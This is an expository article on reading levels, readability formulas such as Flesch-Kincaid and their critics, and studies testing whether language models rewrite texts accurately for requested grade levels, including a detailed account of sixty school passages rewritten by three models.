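# Measuring whether language models write reliably for a given reading and developmental level

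## What it means to write for a reading level

A reading level is an estimate of how hard a text is to read, or of how well a person reads. Schools, publishers, language teachers and hospitals use these estimates to give people texts they can manage. Writers used to adjust texts by hand. People now also ask large language models to do it, for example to explain photosynthesis to a fourth grader or reword a hospital letter for a patient with little schooling. The result nearly always looks simple, but it is harder to tell whether it suits the intended reader, because "reading level" covers several different things and a text can be right on one of them and wrong on another.

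### Texts, readers and ages

Text level is the difficulty someone assigns to a text, as a school grade, a band of grades or a level of language proficiency. Reader level is a person's measured reading ability. People often state both in school grades, but a "fourth-grade text" fits only some fourth graders. MetaMetrics' *Lexile Measures and Grade Levels* (2017), a guide from the company behind a widely used American reading scale, reports that the middle half of fourth graders in a national sample scored between 635L and 950L (the L marks the scale). A child who scores 800L would be in the top quarter of third grade, the middle half of fourth or fifth grade, and the bottom quarter of sixth.

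Developmental level is what we can usually expect a reader of a given age to know, infer and hold in mind, beyond the ability to read the words. A gifted eight-year-old may read every word of a newspaper report on a divorce settlement and miss most of what is going on. MetaMetrics warns teachers that a high reading score does not give a child the background knowledge or maturity that a text for older readers requires. Conversely, an engineer who has just begun to learn English may read it no better than a seven-year-old and still reason about bridges like an engineer. She needs common words and short sentences, but she doesn't need basic ideas about bridges explained.

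The best-known example comes from *Appendix A* of the Common Core State Standards, a supplement on text difficulty to the school standards that most American states adopted. Two common measures, the Flesch-Kincaid grade level and the Lexile scale, rate *The Grapes of Wrath* as suitable for grades 2 and 3, although the novel is not suitable for children that age. It gets this rating because Steinbeck's characters talk in familiar words and plain sentences, and the measures capture little else. The standards therefore ask for three kinds of judgement: a software count of features such as word and sentence length, a trained person's view of the text's structure, meaning and assumed knowledge, and a teacher's decision about the pupil and task.

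### The scales

American school grades run from kindergarten, at about age five, to grade 12, at about seventeen. A fourth grader is nine or ten. Readability formulas estimate a text's level from countable features and often express it as one of these grades. The Flesch-Kincaid grade level (FK grade) uses the length of words and sentences.

A single grade is a finer unit than the measures can support, so the Common Core groups grades into bands. Achieve the Core's *Supplemental Information for Appendix A of the Common Core State Standards* lists the ranges that several measures assign to each band, among them these two:

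| Grade band | Lexile range of texts | FK grade range of texts |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 420L–820L | 1.98–5.34 |
| 4–5 | 740L–1010L | 4.51–7.73 |
| 6–8 | 925L–1185L | 6.51–10.34 |
| 9–10 | 1050L–1335L | 8.32–12.12 |
| 11 to college and career readiness | 1185L–1385L | 10.34–14.2 |

The bands overlap, and FK grades do not match school grades. A text with an FK grade of 7 falls within the ranges for both grades 4–5 and grades 6–8. An evaluator who asks a model for a fifth-grade text and marks it as a failure because its FK grade is 7 is therefore applying a stricter rule than the one in the table. Achieve the Core recommends that teachers use the numbers only to find the band, then use human judgement to choose the grade within it.

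Lexile measures run from below 200L for beginners to above 1600L for advanced readers. A text's measure depends on its sentence length and on how common its words are. Unlike the older formulas, the scale also applies to readers, who can get a Lexile measure from certain reading tests, so a teacher can compare reader and text directly. The comparison is still only a forecast, since pupils who care about a subject often read above their measure.

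Language teachers outside the United States more often use the Common European Framework of Reference, or CEFR, which the Council of Europe launched in 2001. Its six levels run from A1 (beginner) through A2, B1, B2 and C1 to C2 (mastery). According to the Council of Europe's *The CEFR Levels*, each level is defined by "can-do" statements about what people can do, which were not written for any one language. In the Council of Europe's *CEFR Companion volume*, an A1 reader can understand "very short, simple texts a single phrase at a time", while a C1 reader can understand long, complex texts in detail if they can reread the difficult parts.

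Calling a text "B1" is thus a guess that B1 learners will understand it, and the guess depends on who the learners are. According to the companion volume, a B1 reader can read straightforward factual texts on subjects related to their field of interest. A beekeeper at B1 may understand an article about hives but struggle with an equally plain one about mortgages. CEFR levels also don't convert cleanly to school grades, because the framework ranks command of an additional language, often an adult's, whereas grade scales were developed around children who are learning to read while still growing up.

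### Comprehension, reading ease and cognitive load

"Readable", like "level", is a loose term. It can refer to what a reader understands, how smoothly they read, or how much they have to keep in mind.

Comprehension is what a reader has understood after reading a text, and researchers usually measure it by asking questions. Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues (2026) recount in *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* that the makers of many twentieth-century formulas looked for the text features that best predicted readers' scores on such tests. But a score also depends on the questions, as the Council of Europe's *Reading comprehension* tells language test designers. For the same page, a question about the colour of a boat could be easy and one about why its captain turned back could be difficult. Other researchers instead have people rate how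 readable a text seems, which is quicker, but the raters may have little in common with the intended readers.

Reading ease is how smoothly a reader processes a text. An eye tracker can record how long the eyes rest on each word, how many words they skip and how often they jump back. Long rests and frequent jumps back suggest that the text is hard to process. Gruteke Klein and colleagues quote Rudolf Flesch, who devised the best-known readability formulas, regretting in 1948 that there were no data on how easily adults read. He thought such data would be a better criterion than children's test answers. Ease and comprehension can differ, since a patient reader may go over a paragraph three times and then answer every question correctly.

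Cognitive load is the demand a text and its task place on working memory, the small store in which people keep information while they are using it. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* (Morra, Patella and Muscella, 2024) describes the main dispute over the size of that store. Nelson Cowan estimates that adults can hold about four units, and Juan Pascual-Leone estimates about seven. They differ partly over what to count, because Pascual-Leone holds that both the operations a person carries out and the items they keep in mind use capacity. In his theory, capacity begins at one unit at about age three and grows by one roughly every second year, which would give a nine-year-old about four. *Working Memory Capacity as a Dynamic Process* (Simmering and Perone, 2013) surveyed 50 papers and found that estimates almost always rise with age but vary markedly from task to task. A limit of four ideas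 for every fourth-grade text would therefore be rash, but it is much safer to assume that younger readers can hold less in working memory.

Chen, Paas and Sweller (2023), in *A Cognitive Load Theory Approach to Defining and Measuring Task Complexity*, measure complexity by element interactivity, the number of elements a person must hold in mind together. Elements are concepts or procedures that a person has to process and learn, and they interact when the learner cannot understand one without attending to the others at the same time. The symbols of the periodic table hardly interact, because a student can learn that Na stands for sodium without thinking about chlorine. Learning the whole table is difficult because it is long, but the load at any moment is light. Solving a/b = c for a looks like much less work, but Chen and colleagues count 28 interacting elements in it for a beginner. They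 count one for someone who knows the procedure, because that person retrieves the whole solution from long-term memory as a single piece. Element interactivity therefore depends on both the text and the reader.

Cognitive load theory distinguishes intrinsic load, which comes from the content itself, from extraneous load, which comes from how the content is presented. For a given reader, intrinsic load changes only when the content changes or the reader learns something. Extraneous load can change with the layout alone. In one example, the steps of a geometry solution are separate from the diagram, so the learner has to search for each angle and deal with about eight elements. Writing the steps into the diagram may reduce that number to two.

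A writer who simplifies text can remove extraneous load without losing anything, but to reduce intrinsic load the writer must take something out or teach the reader something first. Shortening sentences doesn't guarantee a reduction in either kind of load. The Common Core State Standards note that short, choppy sentences often lack the words that link one idea to the next, so the reader has to work out the connections. Shortening sentences can therefore lower a text's FK grade while making it harder to follow.

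Element counts are rough, as Chen and colleagues concede, because nobody can tell exactly what a reader already knows. Their own examples are inconsistent. They count four interacting elements in memorising the formula for the area of a parallelogram but only one in memorising a much longer trigonometric identity. Elements are even harder to count in prose. They count the ideas in a passage about a rare genetic syndrome and find at least 16 interacting elements, but several of these are symptoms in a list, which a reader could surely take one at a time. They advise experimenters to rely on very large differences in the count, which seems right.

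### Two explanations of the Moon's phases

Vocabulary and load can come apart even in a very short text. The facts in NASA's *What Are the Moon's Phases?*, a page for children, are few. The Sun always lights one half of the Moon. As the Moon travels around the Earth, we see more or less of that lit half, and the cycle from one new moon to the next takes about 29.5 days. Here is a made-up explanation that follows the calendar:

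> The Sun lights one half of the Moon and leaves the other half dark. The Moon goes around the Earth about once a month. For two weeks we see more of the lit half each night. Then we see all of it. After that, we see less of it each night.

And here is one that follows the geometry:

> The Sun lights the half of the Moon that faces it. We see the half that faces us. The Moon goes around the Earth about once a month. As it moves, the two halves line up and then turn apart. We see light only on the part that is in both.

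The calendar and geometry versions look similar on the page. Each has five sentences and 51 words, and no word is longer than two syllables. Their Flesch-Kincaid grades are 1.1 and 1.6, respectively.

A child can understand the calendar version more or less one sentence at a time. Someone who forgets that the Moon's trip lasts a month can still follow the rest. To understand the last sentence of the geometry version, a reader must keep roughly four relations in mind at once: which half of the Moon the Sun lights, which half faces the Earth, how the Moon's motion changes the overlap between those halves, and that the bright shape is where they overlap. That is about as many units as a nine-year-old can handle under Pascual-Leone's theory, though his units are not strictly the same as these relations. A reader who has walked around a lamp holding a ball may remember the whole arrangement as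 one unit.

Some of the extra load is the writer's fault. Readers have to look back to work out which two things "both" refers to. Names such as "the sunny half" and "our half" would help, and so would a drawing. The rest of the load is intrinsic. The calendar version avoids it by stating that we see more of the lit half each night without giving the reason, so a child who asks why will still need the geometry.

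Under the American Next Generation Science Standards' *MS-ESS1-1 Earth's Place in the Universe*, pupils are expected to use a model of the Earth, Sun and Moon to describe the Moon's phases in middle school (grades 6 to 8). According to a table in Oregon State University's *Exploring the Nature of Astronomical Phenomena*, children describe patterns in the sky up to grade 2 and learn in grades 3 to 5 that orbits and rotation cause them. So the geometry version combines first-grade wording with a middle-school idea, a mismatch that a formula based on syllable counts and sentence lengths can't detect. Standards record when schools should teach an idea, though, and a nine-year-old with a good teacher and a lamp may understand the phases sooner.

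### What a test can ask

Suppose a teacher asks a model for ten passages at grade 4, and five come out at grade 2 and five at grade 6. Grade error is the measured text level minus the requested one, so it is positive when the text is too hard. Here it averages zero, which is a perfect score. Hit rate is the share of outputs whose measured level falls inside the requested band. If the teacher accepts anything from grade 3 to grade 5, the hit rate is also zero, because every passage is too easy or too hard. The teacher will hand out only one passage, so it matters more to her that the model hits the level every time than that it does so on average.

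Neither figure measures meaning preservation, which is how far a rewritten text keeps the facts and claims of its source without adding or changing any. If a model received the geometry version and returned the calendar version, every sentence would be true and the text would be easier to read, but the explanation would be missing. A checker who looked only for false statements would not notice the omission.

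Audience calibration is the match between the reader a model was asked to write for and the readers its text actually suits. Measuring it requires readers, or at least good evidence about them, and a decision about which outcome matters. Comprehension matters most for instructions on how much medicine to take, and reading them slowly does little harm. For a story meant to keep a reluctant ten-year-old reading, ease may matter more than a perfect score on questions about the plot.

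## The Flesch-Kincaid formula and its critics

Testing readers is slow and expensive, so people who want to know a text's reading level often start with a formula. Many choose the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which Microsoft Word calculates. Its makers wanted to grade training manuals for sailors and did not have children or computer-written text in mind.

### How sailors' scores became school grades

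In the early 1970s, many people in the US Navy could not read its manuals well. Estimates put the average reading level of enlisted personnel between ninth and tenth grade, and much of the training material was harder than that. Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975) refitted three older formulas to Navy readers and Navy prose in *Derivation of New Readability Formulas*. One was Rudolf Flesch's 1948 Reading Ease score, on which a higher number means an easier text. Users had to look up the matching school grade in a table.

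The team tested 531 people at four technical schools on two bases. Most had joined the Navy less than six months before, straight from high school. Each took the comprehension part of a standard reading test, which gave their reading level as a school grade. Each then worked through nine of eighteen passages from training manuals, averaging about 170 words, on subjects such as pipe repairs, fog and when to salute. Every fifth word was removed, and the reader had to fill in the blanks (a cloze test). Only the exact word counted as correct, though small spelling mistakes were allowed.

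The team then gave each passage a grade. A passage belonged to a grade if half of the sailors who read at that grade filled at least 35 percent of the blanks correctly. The threshold looks low, but it is hard to guess an exact word, and earlier research had equated a cloze score of 35 to 40 percent with 75 percent on a multiple-choice test. By this rule a passage on the role of the Navyman came out at grade 5.5 and one on air currents at 16.3. Finally the team used multiple regression, a method that finds the weights with which some measurements best predict another, to predict these grades from sentence length and word length:

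FK grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

An FK grade of 8 therefore predicts that about half of the sailors who read at an eighth-grade level would reach the threshold.

The sailors understood the passages better than the older formulas predicted, so the Flesch-Kincaid equation rates texts a little more than one grade lower than those formulas do. Kincaid and colleagues attribute this partly to the sailors' familiarity with Navy vocabulary. If they are right, the equation will tend to underestimate how difficult a text is for readers who are new to its subject, as schoolchildren usually are.

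Kincaid and colleagues describe readability formulas as accurate to within one grade, but their own formula is less accurate than that. For the eighteen passages, the FK grade differs from the grade based on sailors' scores by 2.1 on average, and the two are within one grade of each other for only five passages. They have a correlation of about 0.75. The sailors found a passage on rope more than four grades harder than the formula predicts, and the one on saluting three and a half grades easier, perhaps because recruits already knew when to salute. The formula would probably fit new passages even less closely, since the team chose the weights to suit these ones.

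No passage in the study had a grade below 5.5, and none of the readers were children. A Flesch-Kincaid grade of 2 or 4 is therefore an extrapolation beyond the study's data.

### What the formulas count

A 100-word passage with 5 sentences and 150 syllables averages 20 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word, so its FK grade is 7.8 + 17.7 − 15.59, or 9.9. Splitting every sentence in two without changing the words reduces the average to 10 words per sentence. The grade is then 3.9 + 17.7 − 15.59, or 6.0, a drop of almost four grades. To get the same drop from vocabulary alone, a writer would have to remove 33 of the 150 syllables.

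A text's FK grade doesn't depend on the order of its sentences or words. The calendar explanation of the Moon's phases in the previous section would still have a grade of 1.1 if someone reversed the order of its sentences or scrambled the words within each one.

Syllable count is a rough guide to word difficulty too. Anderson and Davison (1986), in *Conceptual and Empirical Bases of Readability Formulas*, point out that most long, rare words in school English are compounds or derivatives, many of which, such as "helplessness", children can work out from their parts. They also list words that are difficult for children, including the one-syllable "tort".

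Other well-known formulas use much the same ingredients:

| Formula | Measure of words | Measure of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Flesch-Kincaid | syllables per word | words per sentence |
| Gunning Fog | share of words with three or more syllables | words per sentence |
| Automated Readability Index (ARI) | characters per word | words per sentence |
| Coleman-Liau | letters per 100 words | sentences per 100 words |
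| Dale-Chall | share of words missing from a list of familiar words | words per sentence |
| Lexile | how common the words are | words per sentence |

The six formulas differ partly for convenience. The Navy liked the ARI because a modified typewriter could count keystrokes while a typist copied the text. A writer can lower the score on any of the six by splitting sentences.

The formulas still disagree about particular texts. In *Readability Formulas May Be Dangerous to Your Textbooks*, Armbruster, Osborn and Davison (1985) applied four of them to one passage from a sixth-grade science textbook. The Spache formula put it at grade 3.1, Gunning's at 4, Dale-Chall at 4.2 and the Fry graph, which plots sentence length against syllables, at 7. If a model had written this passage when asked for a fifth-grade text, an evaluator could report that it was almost two grades too easy or two grades too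 hard, depending on the formula.

### Rewriting to the score

By the early 1980s, readability formulas were used to set rules for writers as well as to measure texts. Some American states would consider a series of reading textbooks only if it met formula criteria, and two thirds of the states that required clear writing in consumer documents specified a formula score. The easiest way for publishers and lawyers to reach the required score was to shorten sentences and swap words.

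Bruce, Rubin and Starr (1981), in *Why Readability Formulas Fail*, give an example from a school reader about trees and forest fires. In the original, a burned tree "will heal its own wounds by growing new bark". An adapter ended the sentence after "wounds" and began a new one with "It will grow new bark". That edit alone lowers the FK grade from about 8 to about 3. But without the word "by", the child has to work out that growing bark is how the tree heals.

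Armbruster and colleagues imagine a biology author who has to satisfy a readability formula. She explains why the pores of a leaf close at night in five short sentences that read like a list: the light fades, photosynthesis slows, carbon dioxide builds up, and so on. She then writes a version that connects the steps with "because", "which makes" and "consequently", and adds that respiration continues to produce carbon dioxide in the dark. The first version has a Flesch-Kincaid grade of about 5.5 and the second about 8.2, so she has to discard the second.

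A story can also be hard to follow despite a low score. The picture book *Don't Forget the Bacon* scores 2.7 on the Spache formula. It is about a boy who repeats his mother's shopping list to himself and muddles it. The reader has to notice when he is rehearsing the list and when he is trying to work out where it went wrong. Bruce and colleagues report that some fourth graders find this difficult, although nearly all the words are easy.

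Davison and Kantor (1982), in *On the Failure of Readability Formulas to Define Readable Texts*, compared four texts, written mainly for adults, with versions that publishers had adapted for weaker readers. Some changes, such as splitting complex sentences and replacing words, seemed intended to reach a readability score, and some of these made the text harder to understand. Other changes, such as putting ideas in a more logical order or allowing for what the reader did not know, could not have been made to improve the score. Davison and Kantor judged that the adaptations worked best where the adapter had behaved like a conscientious writer.

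These criticisms rest on close reading by linguists and educators, who may be wrong about what troubles a ten-year-old, but there is also some evidence from readers. Anderson and Davison describe an experiment by Robert and Veda Charrow on the instructions that judges read to juries. When the Charrows shortened the words and sentences, people remembered no more than before and sometimes less. People remembered and paraphrased the instructions significantly better when the Charrows instead rewrote each one around what it had to convey, although the readability level hardly changed. One sentence on negligence had 17 words both before and after this revision.

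Bruce and colleagues also criticize the formulas' statistical basis, since many early formulas relied on a set of reading exercises whose publishers never meant them as a measure of difficulty. This objection only partly applies to the FK grade. It takes its two variables from Flesch's 1948 formula, which used those exercises, but its weights come from the data on the sailors.

### Five experiments with Navy recruits

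The Navy itself paid for the most thorough test of rewriting. In *The Role of Word Difficulty and Sentence Length in Text Comprehension*, Duffy and U'Ren (1982) took eight passages from a standard reading test and produced three new versions of each. In the first, they replaced difficult words, about an eighth of the total, with common ones. In the second, they rewrote every sentence as a simple sentence with no more than two phrases, adding connecting words where the story needed them. The third combined both changes and was, on average, six grades easier than the original by the FK formula.

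In the first experiment, 230 recruits saw the questions before they read each passage and again afterwards. Easier words raised the average score from 60.0 to 63.3 percent, and simpler sentences had no significant effect. The weaker readers did slightly worse on the version with both changes than on the original. Duffy and U'Ren suspected that the recruits had had enough time to work through the difficult passages, so they tested 571 more under time pressure. This time, easier words raised the weaker readers' scores by about five percentage points. In the third experiment, 124 recruits took a cloze test, the kind that Kincaid and colleagues had used, and scored only 1.5 points higher on the fully simplified passages than on the originals.

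The fourth experiment was the exception. Its 244 recruits saw the questions only after they had finished reading and the passage was gone, so they had to remember as much as they could. Easier words improved the weaker readers' performance by 13 percent. But the version with only easier words, at FK grade 10.1, helped them more than the version with both changes, at grade 5.5.

The results so far could mean that the questions were bad, or that FK grades were unrelated to comprehension in these passages. To check, Duffy and U'Ren went back to the first and fourth experiments and compared the eight passages with one another within each version. A negative correlation between FK grade and right answers would mean that readers tended to do worse on passages with higher grades.

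| Version | Words per sentence | Mean FK grade | Correlation, first experiment | Correlation, fourth experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.3 | 11.5 | −0.70 | −0.57 |
| Easier words | 22.0 | 10.1 | −0.20 | −0.07 |
| Simpler sentences | 9.8 | 7.3 | −0.65 | −0.68 |
| Both | 10.2 | 5.5 | −0.77 | −0.84 |

The Flesch-Kincaid formula predicted fairly well which passages recruits would understand best, except when the passages differed only in wording. Lowering a passage's score by six grade levels barely improved their understanding of it. Short words and sentences often accompany an easy subject and good organisation, but shortening them doesn't make the subject easier or the text better organised.

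The correlations are imprecise because they come from only eight passages. The recruits were young men of about 17 to 20, nine in ten of whom had finished high school, so we may learn little from them about seven-year-olds. Duffy and U'Ren accept that simplification can help when a reader doesn't know a large share of the words, the sentences are extremely complex, and the task requires more than looking something up.

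### Klare's defence

George Klare, a psychologist at Ohio University and the leading authority on readability formulas, distinguished predicting readable writing from producing it. He did so in a 1978 talk that appears in Curran's *Tri-Service Literacy and Readability* (1980). A formula can predict difficulty from any feature that goes along with it, as a doctor can use a thermometer to detect a fever, but a writer who wants to make a text easier needs to know what causes the difficulty. Klare headed this part of the talk "Correlation Need Not Imply Causation" and advised writers never to write to a formula.

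Readability formulas have a good record as predictors. Klare cites one by the psychologist Edmund Coleman that uses only the share of one-syllable words and the number of sentences per 100 words. Its predictions correlated at 0.90 with cloze scores, and at 0.88 when another researcher tested it on new data. Adding counts of pronouns and prepositions raised the 0.90 only to 0.91. Few psychological tests predict as well, and Klare saw little point in looking for better variables.

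Formulas also take little work to apply. Duffy and U'Ren report that the Navy had 25 million pages of technical manuals and added or revised 400,000 a year, far too many to test on sailors. Expert judgment was not a reliable substitute, because judges disagreed about which texts were easier to understand. A formula gives the same score every time, at least when a computer does the counting. When people calculated the older Reading Ease score by hand, its test-retest reliability was only 0.79. Researchers with ten thousand passages from a language model likewise have too many to test on readers.

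Klare also collected 36 experiments in which researchers had changed a text's readability and measured comprehension. The change had a significant effect in 19 of them, mixed results in 6, and no significant effect in 11. These figures probably overstate how often rewriting works, because the 11 experiments with no significant effect all came from unpublished theses and dissertations, and none came from the 9 published studies.

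Klare thought the outcome depended on how hard readers tried and how much time they had. In one experiment he describes, Warren Fass and Gary Schumacher gave 160 college freshmen ten minutes with one of two versions of a passage on enzymes, one at about an eighth- or ninth-grade level and the other at college level. The easier version led to significantly better scores, except among students told that the top five would win five dollars each. Motivated readers can apparently make up for difficult prose. These students may have had to work harder to do so, which a comprehension test would not show.

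The correlation of 0.90 also needs some discounting. Anderson and Davison point out that such figures come from average scores for whole grades and from texts that range from first-grade primers to high school physics. A formula can easily rank a primer below a physics textbook, but a seventh-grade teacher has to choose among books that are all roughly suitable for seventh graders. When two researchers repeated a well-known study with only seventh graders and seventh-grade texts, the share of variance that the text's features explained fell from 80–85 percent to 20–40 percent. Anderson and Davison guess that it would be about 10 percent for individual pupils. Researchers at North Carolina State University compared eight formulas with the performance of 360 pupils in grades 2 to 5, who read six passages aloud. Reading Rockets' *Can Readability Formulas Be Used to Successfully Gauge Difficulty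 of Reading Materials?* reports that the formulas were usually inaccurate. Although the study used only six passages and measured fluency in reading aloud rather than comprehension, it did test children.

The results also depend on how researchers measure comprehension. Klare and Eileen Entin found that Reading Ease scores for seven passages correlated at about 0.7 with cloze scores but hardly at all with answers to multiple-choice questions. The multiple-choice correlation rose to about 0.4 when they adjusted for questions that students could answer without reading the passage. *Readability Formulas, Systems and LLMs are Poor Predictors of Reading Ease* (2025) reports that formulas are also bad at predicting how smoothly people's eyes move through a text.

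Despite these criticisms, a readability formula is still useful for quickly sorting a varied set of texts into a rough order of difficulty, provided the texts were written by people who were trying to communicate something.

### When a model writes to the formula

Bruce and colleagues list conditions for a readability formula's score to be valid. One is that the text is "honestly written", meaning that its writer was trying to communicate rather than to satisfy the formula. Another is that the readers resemble the people on whom researchers validated the formula. If a model is told to write a passage for nine-year-olds at FK grade 4, the passage meets neither condition.

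How useful the FK grade is depends heavily on the model's instructions. Suppose a teacher asks a model to explain photosynthesis to a fourth grader and calculates the FK grade afterwards. Short sentences and easy content tend to occur together in the human writing that models learn from, so they may also occur together in the model's explanation. If an experiment with readers showed that they do, the score would be a useful guide to how easy the content is. Even then, it would be much better at separating a fourth-grade explanation from a college one than at ranking ten explanations all meant for fourth graders.

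Klare defended readability formulas as predictors for texts whose writers had ignored the formulas. That defence no longer applies when the prompt includes a target score, or when a program revises each draft until the score fits. The model can then reach the target by cutting sentences in two, which Kincaid and colleagues remarked in 1975 is easy to do. They kept sentence length in the equation because it improved prediction. In a close relative of the Flesch-Kincaid formula, adding it raised the correlation with passage difficulty from 0.65 to 0.75. Using the Flesch-Kincaid grade as both the target and the proof of success is also circular evaluation, which means scoring a system on the measure it used to choose or edit its output.

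Tanprasert and Kauchak (2021), in *Flesch-Kincaid is Not a Text Simplification Evaluation Metric*, measured how far the score can fall without the text improving. They took the output of five programs that simplify sentences from news articles and deliberately damaged it, for example by inserting a full stop at a random point in each sentence. For one of the best programs, this lowered the average Flesch-Kincaid grade from 5.02 to 1.42. When they also replaced the longest word in every sentence with "the", the average fell to 0.16, which is below first grade.

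Researchers in this field usually report other measures next to the FK grade, but these do not always reveal the trick. BLEU, which scores how many short runs of words a text shares with a human simplification, fell from 0.237 to 0.195 after the random full stops were added. SARI, which also takes account of what a program has added to, kept from and deleted from the original, only fell from 0.363 to 0.361. Adding a full stop to one sentence in ten was enough to move the program ahead of a rival on FK grade, and it barely changed the other two scores.

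Sensible developers wouldn't insert full stops at random, but a program that routinely splits sentences will also lower the FK grade of its output, even if nobody intends it. So will a language model that answers every request for simple writing with strings of six-word sentences. These sentences would be grammatical, which makes them harder to spot than Tanprasert and Kauchak's broken ones. Their study had no human readers, so it doesn't show how often real systems go wrong in this way. It does show that a low FK grade is no evidence of a readable text when the system could have been tuned to produce one.

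A high score is more informative than a low one. If an explanation for fourth graders scores at grade 13, its sentences or words are probably too long, and someone should review it. The warning will sometimes be false, as the biology author's better paragraph shows, but it takes no effort to produce and a person can overrule it.

Redish and Selzer, in *Place of Readability Formulas in Technical Communication*, argue that writers should stop using the formulas and test documents on users instead, because a required score draws attention to words and sentences and away from what gives readers trouble. Tanprasert and Kauchak recommend that developers describe what a system does by reporting average sentence length and syllables per word separately, rather than a grade level. A teacher is less likely to mistake an average of six words per sentence, which is a fact about the passage, for a finding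 about fourth graders.

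## Sixty school passages rewritten for lower grades

The easiest way to test whether a language model can write for a given level is to request text at that level, score it with a readability formula, and compare the score with the level requested. Several groups did this in 2023 and 2024. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, so their error rates are now only of historical interest. But the groups also had to decide what counts as missing the requested level, and anyone running such a test today still has to do the same.

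### Three early tests

In *Know Your Audience*, Rooein, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) asked four models to answer 100 science questions for readers of particular ages and school grades. They scored the answers with Flesch Reading Ease, on which a higher score means easier text. The target was at least 90 for an 11-year-old and no more than 30 for a 22-year-old. ChatGPT's answers averaged 17.3 for 11-year-olds and 17.5 for 22-year-olds. Because it wrote at a graduate level whatever the request, all its answers for 22-year-olds met the target and none of its answers for younger readers did.

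Each of the four models hit the recommended range in about 15 percent of all requests. One model's scores hardly varied, while those of Flan-T5, a Google model, were scattered over the whole scale with little regard to the request and landed in each range now and then. Flan-T5 usually answered in a single sentence of about 12 words. In a sentence that short, replacing a one-syllable word with a four-syllable one lowers the score by about 22 points, which is more than twice the width of the study's narrower ranges.

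ChatGPT's answers for "kids" differed from its answers for adults, even though both sets had the same average Reading Ease, 17.01. A classifier that Rooein and colleagues trained on the answers could tell the two sets apart with an F1 score of 0.95 (1 is perfect). They point out that such a classifier can't show what the difference is. It may have been a simpler explanation or only a friendlier opening.

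Imperial and Tayyar Madabushi (2023), in *Flesch or Fumble?*, had six models continue stories and simplify passages for second graders. No model's average fell within the accepted Flesch-Kincaid range of grades 1 to 3 with any prompt. The models ranked differently on CEFR targets. ChatGPT's stories averaged grade 8.8 when the prompt mentioned no reader and 5.2 when it mentioned grade 2. Naming the Flesch-Kincaid scale made no difference, but adding a description of what the formula counts lowered the average to 4.6. In the test with science questions, the reading level of ChatGPT's answers had barely changed, perhaps because a story can avoid long words more easily than an explanation of mitosis can.

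Huang, Wei and Huang (2024), in *Generating Educational Materials with Different Levels of Readability using LLMs*, gave three models 100 texts to rewrite at a requested Lexile level. Meta's LLaMA-2 did best when the prompt included one example of a rewritten text. Its average error was 173L, 22 percent of its texts were within 50L of the requested level, and 87 percent had at least moved in the right direction. Most of the texts that missed the requested level were too hard.

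A model can improve on one of these measures without improving on the others. Showing GPT-3.5 three examples reduced its average error from 258L to 205L, but the share of texts within 50L of the target stayed at 15 percent, and the share that moved in the right direction fell from 80 to 75 percent. The 50L limit is strict compared with the Lexile range for grades 4–5, which is 270L wide.

Huang and colleagues also read some of the output. The originals averaged 825 words and the rewritten texts 350 to 600, even when the request was for a harder text. Some quotations had changed. Some paragraphs were heavily revised and others untouched, which a single score for the whole article can hide. In the example that opens their paper, the request is for 1500L and the result measures 1560L, but the English is much worse and the idea is no more advanced. The original sentence explained that machine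 learning lets computers learn without explicit programming, and the new one says that it "endows computational devices with the capability to assimilate knowledge sans direct codification".

### The sixty passages

*Evaluating GenAI for Simplifying Texts for Education* (Day, Cirica and colleagues, January 2025) reports the most detailed of these tests. Two experienced educators wrote sixty passages on subjects such as black holes, Vikings and the gymnast Simone Biles. Each passage had about 300 words in four paragraphs and an FK grade of 12. The educators also marked about 15 keywords per passage that the rewritten version had to keep unchanged, because all pupils in a class might later take the same test. They marked about 13 key phrases per passage whose meaning had to stay the same.

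Three models then rewrote every passage for grades 8, 6 and 4: OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B. Day and colleagues tried four ways of prompting them:

- A plain (zero-shot) prompt named the target grade on the Flesch-Kincaid scale and asked for four paragraphs of about 75 words.
- Prompt chaining split the job in two. The model first listed the longest sentences and words, then broke up the sentences and replaced the words.
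- Chain-of-thought prompting showed the model worked examples of the same steps.
- Directional stimulus prompting gave the model a list of keywords and phrases to keep.

The chaining and chain-of-thought prompts instruct the model to make the same changes that lower a Flesch-Kincaid (FK) grade. The prompts in *Classroom AI* (2026) do too, by setting a maximum number of words per sentence. A good FK score with these prompts is therefore weak evidence that the passage is easier to read.

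The fifth method was a multi-agent system in which copies of GPT-4 played different roles. One selected the words and ideas to keep, another wrote the passage, and a third edited it. A manager passed messages between them. A program calculated each draft's FK grade and length, and the editor sent the draft back until both were acceptable. The process took more than four minutes on average and was expensive, at $2.43 for 11 requests to the model. The evaluation was also circular, because the same formula was used to guide the revisions and score the result.

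The systems produced 2,340 passages in total. Day and colleagues discarded 25 from Mixtral with prompt chaining, or 14 percent of that combination's output, because they contained nothing relevant to the original. Some consisted only of a label such as "Paragraph 1:". Excluding them makes sense when comparing reading levels, but a teacher would count them as failures.

The table gives the average FK grade for some of the systems. The standard deviation, in brackets, shows how far individual passages typically fell from that average. Day and colleagues used the middle of each grade as the target, so a passage for grade 6 should score 6.5.

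| System | Grade 4 (target 4.5) | Grade 6 (target 6.5) | Grade 8 (target 8.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, plain prompt | 6.88 (1.20) | 7.66 (1.13) | 8.40 (1.26) |
| Claude 3, plain prompt | 5.36 (1.43) | 6.88 (1.58) | 7.87 (1.49) |
| Mixtral, plain prompt | 6.29 (1.48) | 6.92 (1.45) | 7.78 (1.39) |
| GPT-4 Turbo, keywords supplied | 5.95 (1.13) | 6.61 (1.53) | 7.98 (1.79) |
| Claude 3, keywords supplied | 6.08 (1.52) | 7.84 (1.77) | 9.90 (1.56) |
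| Claude 3, prompt chaining | 3.45 (0.80) | 6.05 (1.28) | 6.16 (1.09) |
| GPT-4, multi-agent | 5.31 (0.95) | 6.73 (0.53) | 8.49 (0.045) |

With a plain prompt, GPT-4 Turbo wrote passages at almost exactly the right level for grade 8, but they became only a grade and a half easier when the requested level dropped by four grades. When Claude 3 was given keywords, the level of its passages changed almost as much as the requested level, but the passages were always about a grade and a half too hard. With prompt chaining, Claude 3 wrote at nearly the same level for grade 8 as for grade 6.

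### The same average from different systems

Suppose three systems each write six passages for grade 6, and any FK grade from 6.0 to 6.9 counts as a hit. The scores are invented:

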